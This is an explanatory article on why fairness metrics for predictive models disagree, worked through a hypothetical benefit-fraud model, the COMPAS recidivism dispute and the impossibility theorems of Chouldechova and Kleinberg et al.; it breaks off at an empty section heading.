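# When Fairness Metrics Disagree: Why One Can Flag Bias and Others Clear the Same Model, and What to Do About It

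## What do fairness metrics measure, and how can they split over one model?

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a predictive model treats two or more groups of people. Auditors compute fairness metrics for models that help institutions decide who gets a loan, a job interview, release on bail or a visit from a fraud investigator. The simplest metrics are gaps, such as the share of men a model flags minus the share of women it flags. Each metric has a matching fairness criterion, which requires the quantity being compared to be equal, or nearly equal, across the groups. The range within which a metric counts as a pass is its cut-off, which has to be chosen separately.

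In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) counted 45 fairness metrics in one software toolkit, IBM's AIF360. Most of the common ones for yes-or-no predictions are calculated from the same four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Even when every calculation is correct, one model can pass some of these metrics and fail others on the same data.

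### Four counts per group

Models of this kind usually produce a score, a number that should rise with the chance of some outcome. Somebody then picks a decision threshold, and the model flags everyone who scores above it. Where the threshold belongs depends on what mistakes cost. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook, explain that if a wrong flag does much more damage than a missed case, the threshold should go up. Whether a flag was right depends on the recorded outcome: the loan went unpaid, the defendant was back in custody within two years, the benefit claim turned out to be invalid. (Records can be wrong, and wrong more often for one group than for another, but leave that aside for now.)

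Take a model that flags people on benefits for investigation. It scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. A "true case" is a person whose claim is invalid. Half of group A are true cases and a fifth of group B, so the base rates, the shares of each group with the outcome, are 0.5 and 0.2. The model flags 500 people in A, 400 of them correctly, and 200 people in B, 160 of them correctly. Suppose also that somebody has checked the people the model left alone, which real agencies often have not done. That fills in the whole table, which statisticians call a confusion matrix:

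| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True case** | True positives: A 400, B 160 | False negatives: A 100, B 40 | A 500, B 200 |
| **Valid claim** | False positives: A 100, B 40 | True negatives: A 400, B 760 | A 500, B 800 |
| **Total** | A 500, B 200 | A 500, B 800 | 1,000 each |

"Positive" here means only that the model flagged the person. It carries no suggestion of good news.

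### What each criterion conditions on

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, build a catalogue of fairness definitions by drawing up one such table per group and comparing rates between the tables. The definitions differ mostly in the denominator, the set of people over whom a rate is calculated. Some rates are calculated over everyone in the group, others over people with the same true outcome, and others over people who got the same prediction. The textbook's chapter *Classification* sorts dozens of proposals into three families (independence, separation and sufficiency) that closely match this division.

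In the formulas, Ŷ = 1 means that a person is flagged, Y = 1 means that the person is a true case, and S is the score. P(x | y) is the share of people described by y who are also described by x.

**Everybody in the group.** Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the model flags both groups at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B)

Demographic parity compares selection rates, calculated from the table as (true positives + false positives) / everyone, so it does not depend on the true outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to this. First, an employer could pick qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, and still pass as long as the percentages matched. Second, even a perfect predictor fails where base rates differ. In the benefit example, a model that flagged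 every true case and nobody else would flag 500 people in A and 200 in B. According to *Common fairness metrics*, from the guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, demographic parity makes sense if the data misrepresent the world, or if they accurately represent a world that is unjust.

A conditional version compares flag rates only among people who share another trait, such as education or the department they applied to. It can reverse the plain version's result. Fairlearn's guide gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where men had the higher overall admission rate. Women tended to apply to more competitive departments, and only four of 85 departments showed a bias against women, while six showed one against men. The result therefore depends on which trait the auditor chooses. An employer who sets needless educational requirements to keep a group out will appear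 fair if the auditor compares only people with equal education.

Equal accuracy also counts among everybody. It holds when the share of correct predictions of either kind, (true positives + true negatives) / everyone, is the same:

P(Ŷ = Y | A) = P(Ŷ = Y | B)

Berk and colleagues note that few people use overall accuracy as a fairness metric, because it combines accuracy on positive cases with accuracy on negative ones and gives a correct "no" the same weight as a correct "yes".

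**People with the same true outcome.** The false positive rate (FPR) is the share wrongly flagged among people without the outcome, false positives / (false positives + true negatives). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share missed among people with it, false negatives / (false negatives + true positives). One minus the FNR is the true positive rate, the share of true cases the model catches. Hardt and colleagues defined equalized odds as the condition that, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group:

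P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires both the false positive rate and the true positive rate to match across groups. A perfect predictor always passes, which was part of the attraction. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" also proposed a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which considers only cases where y = 1 and so requires only equal true positive rates.

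**People with the same prediction.** Here one starts from the flag and looks at how often it was right. Predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it, holds at a given threshold when

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, B)

Predictive parity requires true positives / (true positives + false positives) to match across groups. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) lists both this definition and a second one under the same name, which also requires the share of true cases among unflagged people to match. "Predictive parity" below means the first.

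Calibration by group applies the same idea to the score, before anyone has chosen a threshold. Among people with the same score, the outcome should be equally common in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s

Some authors also require this share to equal the score, so that 30% of the people who score 0.3 are true cases. The difference is minor, since relabeling the scores can always make the two match.

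Individual fairness and counterfactual fairness concern how a model treats each person, rather than how rates compare between groups. A model is individually fair if it treats similar people similarly, given some measure of who is similar for the task. It is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had that person been of another race or sex.

### One model, three passes and five failures

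Deciding whether a gap counts as bias requires a cut-off. Majumder and colleagues report that AIF360 treats gaps between -0.1 and 0.1 as fair, and Holistic AI's *Metrics*, the guide to another toolkit, uses the same range for its "fair area". This range is a convention, and the example uses 0.1 as its cut-off.

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Gap | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (demographic parity) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Fail |
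| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 | Fail |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Fail |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Pass |
| Equalized odds, larger of the two gaps | | | 0.15 | Fail |
| Average odds difference | | | 0.075 | Pass |
| Share of flags that are correct (predictive parity) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | Pass |
| Share of unflagged people who are true cases | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Fail |

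The model wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. These errors account for one in five people flagged in each group (100 of 500 and 40 of 200), so an investigator who opens a flagged file is equally likely to find a valid claim in either group. But the same errors affect one in five people with valid claims in group A (100 of 500) and one in twenty in group B (40 of 800), so a person with a valid claim is four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B.

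The comparison of missed cases also depends on the denominator. The model misses 100 cases in A and 40 in B, which is a fifth of the true cases in each group, so it passes on true positive rates. But the missed cases make up 0.20 of the people it did not flag in A and 0.05 in B. The model therefore fails the stricter definition of predictive parity but passes Chouldechova's, with a gap of exactly zero. If an audit report gave only the name of the criterion, readers could not tell which of these results the audit had found.

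AIF360 computes average odds difference as the mean of the FPR gap and the true positive rate gap, which here is (0.15 + 0) / 2 = 0.075. The FPR gap alone is outside the cut-off, but averaging it with zero brings the result inside, so the model passes. Fairlearn uses the larger of the two gaps instead, which is 0.15, so the model fails. The same predictions therefore pass with one widely used toolkit and fail with the other, although both measure how far the model departs from equalized odds.

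Averaging can also cancel gaps entirely, which is worse than diluting them. Suppose a model's FPR were 0.2 higher in one group and its true positive rate 0.2 lower. That group would have more of its innocent members flagged and fewer of its true cases caught, yet the average odds difference would be zero, the value that according to AIF360's documentation "indicates equality of odds". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* warns of this masking. AIF360 also offers a version that averages the absolute gaps, which would return 0.2 here. That version prevents cancelling but not dilution, and it still gives 0.075 on the benefit model. Of all the passes in the table, this is the easiest to discount, because the two separate gaps give strictly more information than their average.

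The table leaves out calibration by group because it depends on the model's scores, which the four counts don't show. Suppose that in group A, 500 people scored 0.8 and 500 scored 0.2, while in group B, 200 scored 0.8, 50 scored 0.2 and 750 scored 0.04. Suppose also that in both groups, each score equals the share of people with that score who are true cases. The score is then perfectly calibrated by group, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the table above exactly. All the failures in the table can therefore occur even when the score is calibrated by group.

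The model's pass on predictive parity is more fragile. With the threshold lowered to 0.1 and the scores unchanged, the model flags all 1,000 people in group A, 500 of them correctly, and 250 people in group B, 170 of them correctly. Its flags are right 50% of the time in A and 68% of the time in B, a gap of 18 percentage points. Chouldechova points out that calibrated scores can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold because the groups' scores above it may be distributed differently. Calibration depends only on the scores, while predictive parity also depends on the threshold, but people who defend a model often cite the two as if they were one finding.

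### Names that hide the split

Some apparent agreements and conflicts between metrics depend on which outcome is labeled 1, as with equal opportunity. Hardt and colleagues had in mind that Y = 1 is the "advantaged" outcome, such as paying back a loan, and that people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting one. In a fraud model, the label 1 normally goes to what the model is meant to detect, the invalid claim. Software that computes "equal opportunity" on those labels compares the shares of invalid claims caught, which are 0.80 in both groups, so the model passes. But the people who should get the good outcome, being left alone, are those with valid claims. The model leaves alone 80% of them in group A and 95% in group B, so it fails by 0.15. Berk and colleagues read the criterion in this second way for criminal justice, where they apply it to people who did not reoffend. The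 *Classification* chapter calls the inverted labels "a frequent source of terminological confusion".

Sources don't all define the false positive rate the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines it as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait out of all the people *predicted* to have it. Statisticians call that quantity the false discovery rate, and in the benefit example it is 0.20 in both groups. A reader using the encyclopedia's definition would therefore conclude that the model has equal false positive rates, although by the usual definition one group's rate is four times the other's. It helps to check the denominator in any audit before arguing about the result.

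### The same numbers in real disputes

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model like the one in the example to pick out suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department acknowledged in its own analysis that the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, and weighed this against how often a human decision-maker rejected the advance after a referral. The first measure is a flag rate. The second is similar to predictive parity, but uses a human's decision in place of the true outcome. In its assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department considers the statistics alongside other factors, including the scale of the fraud and the effect on claimants, to judge whether the model is a reasonable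 and proportionate control.

Criticism of a Swedish fraud model drew on other metrics in the table. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the social insurance agency's model selected women, migrants, low earners and people without a university education too often. They also found higher false positive rates for these groups, meaning the model was more likely to flag members who had done nothing wrong. The agency stopped using the model after the country's data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

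A model can also have equal error rates and fail predictive parity, so neither test is simply the stricter one. In an invented example from Berk and colleagues, a model predicts failure on parole for 1,000 women, half of whom fail, and 1,500 men, two-thirds of whom fail. The false positive rate and the false negative rate are both 0.40 for each sex, so equalized odds holds exactly. Accuracy is 0.60 for both sexes. The model predicts success for 50% of the women and 47% of the men, so it passes demographic parity at a cut-off of 0.1. But it fails predictive parity, because its predictions of failure are wrong for 40% of the women and 25% of the men, and its predictions of success are wrong for 40% of the women and 57% of the men. The benefit model has the opposite results, passing predictive parity and failing the other three tests. In both examples the groups have different base rates, and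 Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ, a model that wrongly flags some people cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates.

A department that wanted to keep the benefit model could report that a flag is equally reliable in both groups, that the model catches the same share of invalid claims in both, and that the average odds difference is within the usual range. An organisation speaking for claimants in group A could answer that people with valid claims in group A are investigated at four times the rate of those in group B. All of these statements are correct, so rechecking the calculations can't settle which results should take priority.

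## Why did two analyses of the COMPAS risk score reach opposite verdicts?

The best-known dispute over which fairness metric should take priority concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to offend again. *Machine Bias*, published by the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica on 23 May 2016, concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, analyzed the same data and found no racial bias, as did three outside researchers, even though the two sides agreed on most of the numbers.

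### What COMPAS scores, and who uses it

Tim Brennan, then a professor of statistics, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989 and developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions ask, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail or prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, but none asks about race. Northpointe did not publish the exact formula.

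COMPAS gives each defendant separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of recidivism (committing a new offence), violence and failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica got its data, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

Elsewhere, the scores have affected sentences. In Wisconsin, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail in a plea deal. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, overturned the deal and gave him two years in state prison. Brennan later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. Babler then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score.

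### How ProPublica built its data

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records through 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found an error rate of 3.75%.

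The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is an imperfect stand-in for an offence. Two years is the period that Northpointe's own guide for practitioners gives for the score. They excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They counted any score above low as a flag, including medium scores because, according to the same guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies". Dropping people without two years of follow-up left 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

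The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The table below shows the main metrics, calculated from ProPublica's counts, with the same cut-off of 0.1 as in the benefit example.

| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Verdict at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 2,174 of 3,696 (59%) | 854 of 2,454 (35%) | Fail |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) | Fail |
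| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) | Fail |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) | Pass |
| Share of unflagged people with a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) | Pass |
| Accuracy | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) | Pass |

ProPublica based its charge of bias mainly on COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be flagged as higher risk, while COMPAS failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than Black ones.

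ProPublica also ran a regression and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to be rated medium or high risk, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. Because it adjusts for later reoffending, the regression compares people with the same outcome, much as a false positive rate does. It is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that such comparisons measure bias.

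### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejects the finding of racial bias. William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Northpointe co-founder Tim Brennan made the detailed case in a 2016 paper. They defended COMPAS on predictive parity, meaning that a similar share of flagged defendants in each group went on to reoffend. They also found that the score ranked defendants about equally well within each race.

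The paper explains the gap in false positive rates as a natural result of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions. If more people in one group have high scores, more of its members who never reoffend will have high scores too. Chouldechova's proof partly supports Northpointe, because it shows that COMPAS could not have met both sides' criteria when the groups' base rates were so different.

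Northpointe also said ProPublica's error figures were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge looking at a score doesn't yet know who will reoffend, so she can't use a rate calculated only over people who did not reoffend to decide how far to trust a high-risk score.

### The outside researchers' reply

The other reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, appeared in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS and did not support using risk scores at sentencing. They objected that ProPublica had ignored the established way of testing for bias, which comes from educational and psychological testing. Under that method, a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups.

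They took the 5,278 Black and white defendants in one of ProPublica's files and compared the share with a new arrest at each risk level:

| Risk level | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

This is close to calibration by group, though not exact. At every level, Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. We would expect the opposite if the score overstated the risk of arrest for Black defendants relative to white ones, so these differences count against ProPublica's charge.

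Flores and colleagues then tested whether race helped predict a new arrest once the score was known. With only age and sex in the model, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adding the score reduced this ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. The effect of each extra point on the score did not differ by race either. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants.

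Their objection to the choice of sample is less convincing. Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, and Flores and colleagues considered ProPublica's use of pretrial defendants "sufficient grounds to discredit their study". But their own analysis used the same defendants, so the objection would also discredit their finding of no bias. Broward County was also scoring people before trial.

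### ProPublica's answer

In its response, ProPublica accepted that higher arrest rates would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk group, but called this "not the whole story". Judges are the main users of the score, and a flag is about equally informative to them in either group, but defendants are concerned about being wrongly flagged. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a system could be calibrated and still be unfair to different groups. Danielle Citron, a law professor, connected the issue to due process, which she said is meant to prevent false accusations.

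The same response misstates the main finding. It says that COMPAS misclassified 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants it rated higher-risk. Those figures are actually the percentages of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher-risk. Among defendants rated higher-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the gap is small and in the opposite direction.

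ProPublica also argued that COMPAS had put too many Black defendants in the higher-risk group (59%, when only 51% reoffended) and too few white defendants (35%, when 39% reoffended). These differences depend on the threshold. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, a threshold that flagged only high scores would select 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants, far below the share of each group that reoffended.

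Northpointe had also objected to the threshold, because counting medium scores as flags inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in a technical response that the disparity grew when only high scores counted. Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend (16% against 5%). Flores and colleagues' tables show a similar pattern, with the higher threshold lowering the false positive rate from 42% to 14% for Black defendants and from 22% to 5% for white defendants. The ratio between the groups rose from about 1.9 to 2.9, but the difference fell from 20 percentage points to 9, which would pass at a cut-off of 0.1 (10 percentage points).

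The technical response also wrongly claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's table puts the chances at 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. The claim came from likelihood ratios, which divide the true positive rate by the false positive rate and measure how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, but white defendants started from lower odds. Their odds before considering the score were 0.65 (966 who reoffended to 1,488 who did not), compared with 1.06 for Black defendants (1,901 to 1,795). Multiplying these odds by the ratios gives 1.45 and 1.70, or chances of 59% and 63%.

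### The error in the data

Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the defendants by assessment date in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* and found a mistake that ProPublica and both replies had missed. Since the criminal records stopped on 1 April 2016, nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data, and removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

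| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates could not change because the 998 extra people had all reoffended. The false negative rates barely changed because their mix of scores was much the same as that of the other reoffenders. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction.

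The correction matters more for the defence of COMPAS, which relied on predictive values. The gap between the groups is still only about six points, so COMPAS still passes predictive parity at a tolerance of 0.1. That test only compares reliability between groups, so a score can pass even if its flags are often wrong in all of them. COMPAS flags turn out to be much less reliable than either side had thought, and for white defendants they were wrong slightly more often than right.

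Later papers on COMPAS also describe both calibration and unequal error rates. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) treats the scores as approximately calibrated by race and assigns each score the same reoffending rate in both groups. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that false positive rates for predictions of violence were 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

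*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) also reports replicating the unfairness that ProPublica found, but it gives a false negative rate of nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else, whereas ProPublica's rate for Black defendants was 28%. The figures make sense if "positive" here means a person who does not reoffend. The same inversion of labels makes "equal opportunity" ambiguous.

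### What each verdict assumed

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, and ProPublica's critics found no bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that "Both were right" because the two sides were measuring different things. Both sides' measurements were right, but their conclusions are compatible only if they meant different things by "bias".

ProPublica's inference from unequal error rates to bias holds only if a fair model must have equal error rates. Northpointe's defense holds only if predictive parity is enough to make a model fair, and Flores and colleagues' defense holds only if calibration is enough. Someone who thinks calibration is only one of several requirements can accept every number in both replies and still think COMPAS unfair. It is also possible to accept all of ProPublica's numbers and think COMPAS fair, by treating a gap in error rates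 as a warning sign that may have an innocent explanation.

The two assumptions contradict each other when applied to COMPAS, because the score roughly meets one side's criteria and clearly fails the other's. Both assumptions could also be false, in which case neither argument shows whether COMPAS is fair.

Neither side argued for its assumption at length. ProPublica came closest with Citron's point about due process. That point is a reason to care about wrongly flagged people, but it doesn't show that the rate of wrong flags must be equal across races. Flores and colleagues appealed to professional testing standards, which support their narrower conclusion that they found no "predictive bias", meaning a score that predicts differently by group. Their broader conclusion, that there was no evidence of *racial* bias, also requires the assumption that predictive bias is the only kind a risk score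 can have.

Researchers still disagree about this. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson wrote in 2018 that unequal false positive rates did not measure racial bias as she defined it, and that most other researchers did not use them as a measure of it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites her but disputes the defence that different base rates explain the disparity. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy* combines fairness and accuracy into one overall value, which changes with the weight given to each. COMPAS scored highest when all the weight was on equal opportunity, even though the paper had found it significantly unfair by that criterion. This odd result suggests that besides choosing weights, someone has to decide how large a gap in error rates is as bad as a given loss of accuracy.

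## When is disagreement mathematically unavoidable?

Unequal base rates rule out some combinations of fairness criteria for nearly any model, so part of the COMPAS result was mathematically unavoidable. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying educational and employment tests published similar results in the 1960s and 1970s. Two newer proofs, prompted by the COMPAS dispute, now dominate the discussion. One is about yes-or-no flags and the other about scores, and both take only a few lines.

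### An identity for flags

Chouldechova's proof starts from an equation that links four quantities within one group. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains pn true cases, and the model catches a share 1 − FNR of them, so

true positives = pn × (1 − FNR)

Write PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are correct, which is what predictive parity compares. If 80% of flags are correct, there are 20 wrong flags for every 80 correct ones. In general,

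false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this number by the (1 − p)n people without the outcome. The n cancels, which leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. The second is the number of wrong flags per correct flag, and the third is the share of true cases the model catches. Both the invented benefit model and COMPAS (on ProPublica's original counts) fit:

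| Group | Odds, p/(1 − p) | Wrong flags per correct flag | Share of true cases caught | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit model, A | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Benefit model, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| COMPAS, white defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

In the benefit model, the second and third factors are the same for both groups, but the odds are four times as high in A, so the false positive rate must be four times as high too. Retraining can't change this while those two factors stay equal. In general, if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of their odds.

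Two kinds of model avoid this disagreement. The first never flags anyone wrongly, so it has a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of zero in every group, though it may still miss many true cases. The second catches no true cases, which makes it useless in practice.

As Chouldechova points out, the identity explains why COMPAS had unequal error rates, but it does not determine how large the gap is or which error rate it affects. The odds of a new arrest were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, so with equal PPV and equal FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would also have been 1.63 times as high. It was 1.91 times as high, mostly because COMPAS also correctly flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

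### The same conflict for scores

Since the identity applies to flags, one might hope to avoid the conflict by judging the score itself, before anyone picks a decision threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, closed off that route. They considered three conditions on a score between 0 and 1:

- **Calibration within groups.** In each group, a share s of the people who score s are true cases. This is the stricter kind of calibration, in which the scores are also correct as probabilities.
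- **Balance for the negative class.** People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** True cases have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

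The first step of the proof is to add up the scores in a group. If 100 people score 0.3, their scores sum to 30, and by calibration 30 of them are true cases. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group sum to its number of true cases. Dividing both totals by the size of the group shows that the average score equals the base rate p.

Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of true cases. The group's average score is a weighted mean of the two, so

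(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If both groups have the same x and y but different odds, this equation can hold for both only when y = 1, which makes x = 0. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, every true case must then score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

The calibrated score behind the benefit model satisfies the equation. True cases have similar average scores in the two groups, 0.68 in group A and 0.656 in group B. People with valid claims have very different averages, 0.32 in group A and 0.086 in group B. Because the groups' base rates differ, this score could not have been balanced for both true cases and valid claims.

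The proof applies whether human judges or software produced the scores, and whatever the scores predict. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women than in men. The test must misstate the risk for at least one sex, assign different average risks to male and female non-carriers, or assign different average risks to male and female carriers.

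Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. Giving everyone the shared base rate as their score always meets them, but that score doesn't distinguish between individuals. The most accurate calibrated score may still be unbalanced, and balancing it then reduces accuracy. So when groups have equal base rates, a conflict between metrics isn't forced in the same way, though removing it may still reduce accuracy.

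### Demographic parity conflicts with both

Calibration within groups makes a group's average score equal its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore can't have the same average score, as demographic parity for scores would require. Matsui Smola and Smola work through all three pairs of criteria in their strict form for scores, when base rates differ:

| Pair of criteria | Scores that satisfy both |
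|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only scores unrelated to the outcome |
| Equalized odds and calibration by group | Only perfect scores |
| Demographic parity and calibration by group | None |

For flags, the last conflict depends on which definition of predictive parity the auditor uses. Suppose the benefit agency flags 200 people in each group, 160 of them correctly. Flag rates and PPV are equal across the groups, so the model passes demographic parity and Chouldechova's version of predictive parity, yet it misses 68% of the true cases in group A and 20% in group B. The model fails the stricter version, which also compares unflagged people, because 340 of the 800 unflagged people in A are true cases, compared with 40 of the 800 in B.

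The main theorem in the same paper applies even when base rates are equal. If the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate some other criterion. The result is sound, but "criterion" here covers nearly any comparison of averages between groups, including ones nobody would consider a matter of fairness. An auditor can conclude that passing a list of criteria doesn't prove a model fair, but the theorem gives no reason to think that the next failure will matter morally.

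### How large is the forced gap?

Auditors rarely demand exact equality, so an unavoidable gap may be small enough to pass an audit. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score meets the three conditions to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the average score of true cases is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups. The function f(ε) is √ε multiplied by the larger of 1 and 3√ε + 3/4, so it approaches zero as ε does.

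However, f shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. It is about 0.32 at a tolerance of 5% and still about 0.105 at 1%. At 5%, the theorem therefore doesn't constrain groups whose base rates differ by less than 32 percentage points, such as those in the benefit model, which differ by 30. The exact equation is much stricter for a particular pair of groups. For the benefit score to stay calibrated and meet both balance conditions to within 5%, true cases in group B would need an average score of about 0.94, compared with 0.656 now.

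For flags, Chouldechova's identity gives the forced gap directly. The table shows how far apart the false positive rates must be if PPV is the same in both groups and the model catches 80% of true cases in each:

| Base rates | Forced FPR gap if 80% of flags are correct | Forced FPR gap if 60% of flags are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.022 | 0.059 |
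| 0.39 and 0.51 (as in COMPAS) | 0.080 | 0.214 |
| 0.20 and 0.50 (as in the benefit model) | 0.150 | 0.400 |

At a cut-off of 0.1, a model could pass all three comparisons in each of these cases if the base rates differed by five points. With base rates like those in the COMPAS data, a model whose flags are right 80% of the time could still pass all three, but one whose flags are right 60% of the time could not.

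A similar rule holds for scores. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived it for any score that is calibrated over the whole population, even if not within each group. They add up three violations: the gap in average score among true cases, the same gap among everyone else, and the miscalibration between groups. Each has a weight that depends on how many people it concerns and how evenly the groups mix there. The weighted sum always equals

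mean squared error × (group A's share of true cases − group A's share of everyone else)

Elzayn and Goldin call this product the total unfairness budget. For the benefit score it is 0.114 × (0.714 − 0.385), or about 0.038. Miscalibration accounts for none of this total because the score is calibrated in each group. The gap among people with valid claims accounts for about 95%, and the gap among true cases accounts for the rest. An adjustment that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only redistribute the total among these three violations, whereas a more accurate score reduces it. In experiments on benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness interventions mostly reduce one violation while increasing another, and that interventions that reduce accuracy tend to increase the total.

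The identity has a weakness as a measure of fairness, which they acknowledge, because violations in opposite directions cancel in the sum, as in the average odds difference. A small budget therefore doesn't guarantee small violations. The rule also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. For outcomes such as income, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect prediction is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

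### Giving up part of a criterion

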